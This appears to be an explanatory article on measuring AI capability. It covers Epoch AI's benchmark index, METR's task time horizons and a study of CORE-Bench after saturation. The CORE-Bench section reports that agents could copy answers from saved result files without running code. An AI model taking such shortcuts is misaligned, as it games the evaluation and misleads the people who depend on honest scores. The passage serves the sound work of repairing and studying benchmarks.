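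The slope reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's problems varies. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability, and the slope is steep. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4: ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but Epoch AI notes that it probably saturates sooner.

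Software looks for the values of C, the difficulties D and the slopes α that together best reproduce all the observed scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, and gives a range of plausible values for each estimate. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful.

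Models tested on several benchmarks connect the easy ones to the hard ones. In data Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index, Llama 2 7B solved 17% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and GPT-4 solved 92%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 solved only 1% and GPT-5 solved 91%. GPT-4's results on both benchmarks therefore link Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and the index puts Llama 2 7B at about 98, GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at about 150. GSM8K can no longer rank new models, but it still fixes the lower end of the scale.

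A link through GPT-4 alone would be weak because its scores on both tests are close to the ends of the range, where very different capabilities produce almost the same score. The index relies on many models and on tests of intermediate difficulty. It excludes any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

### Where HumanEval would fall on the scale

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists GSM8K, MMLU and other old tests, but not HumanEval or MBPP. HumanEval's position on the index's scale can still be estimated from models that have both an index value and a HumanEval score. A curve fitted through Llama 2 13B and GPT-4o gives HumanEval a difficulty of about 114 and a slope of about 0.16. The other rows of the table show how well the curve predicts scores not used to fit it.

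| Model | Index value | HumanEval score (%) | Score the curve predicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 105.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 (used for the curve) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 67 to 88.4 | 85.8 |
| GPT-4o | 128.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 (used for the curve) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | 92.0 | 92.2 |
| o1-mini | 136.8 | 97.6 | 97.2 |
| o4-mini, high setting | 143.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| o3, high setting | 144.3 | 88.4 | 99.1 |
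| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 94.5 to 96.3 | 99.6 |

The same calculation with Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 puts GSM8K at about 109, so the two tests are similarly hard for models. Between o4-mini and GPT-5, the HumanEval curve rises by only 0.6 percentage points, or about one problem. Near the middle of the curve, the same gain in capability would raise the score by about 38 problems.

The curve fits four of the six remaining models well, but because it was drawn through only two models, the fit could be partly luck. The low scores for o3 and GPT-5 may come from their set-ups. But some models depart from the curve because of what they learned. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model, has an index value of 104.2, slightly below Llama 2 13B's. Even before instruction tuning, it solved 43.9% of HumanEval, more than twice Llama's share.

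A single number can't show that a model is unusually strong at some tasks and weak at others. Ho and colleagues found the same problem with Claude models, which did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places in photographs.

Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. When Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. It does this for the first version of FrontierMath, in which 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers were faulty. When the error rate is unknown, as with MBPP+, the calculation would treat impossible problems as difficult ones.

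Because results on individual problems are often unavailable, the index uses each benchmark's total score. Splitting one test into two similar halves would therefore nearly double its influence. Statistical models of individual problems avoid this, but they need much more data.

Old tests can't distinguish between the best models, so the index still needs benchmarks that those models partly fail. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also the least certain. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty, because almost every model scores near zero on them at first.

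### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

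1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow person affects less than the ordinary one.
2. An AI agent attempts every task six times.
3. Software fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
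4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 91% chance on a 12-minute task and a 9% chance on a 20-hour task. The formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

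A scale in hours has no maximum, so METR can add longer tasks and still compare new models with old ones. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

HumanEval's problems would be at the short end of this scale. The dataset contains no human completion times, but a competent programmer probably needs a few minutes to write a function of about eight lines. METR puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If β is 1, a model with that horizon would solve 96.5% of five-minute tasks, and one with a 16-hour horizon would solve 99.5%. A sevenfold difference in time horizon would therefore change the number of HumanEval problems solved by only about five.

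The time people need is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks this short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

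Longer tasks that take people similar amounts of time can also differ in difficulty for a model. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

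Faulty tasks limit the success rates at which METR can measure time horizons. METR estimated in a January 2026 note that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

METR is also running out of hard tasks. It called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report. Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show where its success-rate curve crosses 50%, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

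In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), METR says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models still have room to improve on these tasks, but unit tests can't grade them.

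The two scales broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Epoch AI has since added METR's results to the index, so the index is no longer an independent check on them.

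### What CORE-Bench still shows after accuracy saturates

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers retire benchmarks too early, because a test on which the best models get almost everything right may still show which of them is cheaper or more reliable. They tested this idea on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce a result from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data.

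They first repaired the test. They read the agents' logs with the help of a language model and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some cases an agent could copy the answer from a file of saved results without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, including ten new ones.

Nadgir and colleagues then tested 20 combinations of a model, its settings and a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps). The best combination solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. A one-task lead is not significant, so the top combinations could not be ranked by accuracy.

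Other measurements still separated them:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- **Reliability.** Five agents repeated the test five times. Those with higher average accuracy also gave more consistent results. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.
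- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 at its medium setting solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with CORE-Agent and 82.1% with another scaffold, OpenCode.
- **Kinds of failure.** Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Consistency reaches its maximum when accuracy does, because an agent that solves every task in every run is also perfectly consistent. Cost and self-assessment can remain useful measures after that, because cost has no such limit and agents that are nearly always right can still misjudge whether their answers are correct.

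To test agents on unfamiliar material, Nadgir and colleagues wrote 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science. Twelve agents, all using Codex CLI, solved between 84.2% and 100% of them. These high scores on new subjects count against the idea that the agents had only adapted to the original tasks. But the best agent solved only three more tasks than the worst, so the new set could not rank them either.

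The study also tested whether an agent helps people. Five researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, making 25 attempts by hand and 25 with GPT-5.4. The attempts by hand took 2.11 times as long, and five of them reached the three-hour limit, while none of the assisted ones did. The agent did the work alone in 19 of its 25 sessions. The sample is small, the five participants were co-authors of the study, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct.

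Some of these measures would work for HumanEval. Its problems take little compute to rerun, and repeated runs can show how reliably a model solves them, as they did for GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+. HumanEval offers less to study in other respects because a model answers in one reply, without choosing tools, repairing a failed installation or inspecting a long log.

Nadgir and colleagues cite the move from HumanEval to HumanEval+ as an example of retiring and replacing a benchmark. But EvalPlus kept the 164 problems and improved the tests, which is closer to what Nadgir and colleagues did.

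### Changing what a test asks for

Epoch AI proposed in May 2026 that benchmark makers give up at least one of four features of classic reasoning tests. These tests use only text, contain tasks that take people hours at most, are easy to grade, and cover work that human experts do better than models. HumanEval and MBPP had all four features in 2021, but human experts no longer do better than models on them.

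| Feature | HumanEval and MBPP | Example of a test without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | Matching furniture parts to steps in a picture manual, where top models scored around 40% |
| Short tasks | Yes, probably minutes each | MirrorCode, in which models rebuild whole programs |
| Easy to grade | Yes, with unit tests, though some are faulty | The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions |
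| Experts do better | Probably in 2021, but the best models now leave people almost no room to do better | PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems improve other models |

Longer tasks do not guarantee that a benchmark will last. MirrorCode asks models to rebuild existing programs, and grading is still easy because software can compare the new program's output with the original's. On the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski said that models had rebuilt a text-formatting program whose original has about 16,000 lines of code, which he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. The hardest programs, with around 100,000 lines, were still unsolved at the time, but he expected models to rebuild them with a larger budget. A precise specification lets a model check its own progress, so length alone may add little difficulty.

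Tests of work without a precise specification may last longer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. Such tests cost more because people have to judge the results, and two groups of judges may apply different standards, whereas HumanEval's cruder unit tests apply the same standard to every model.
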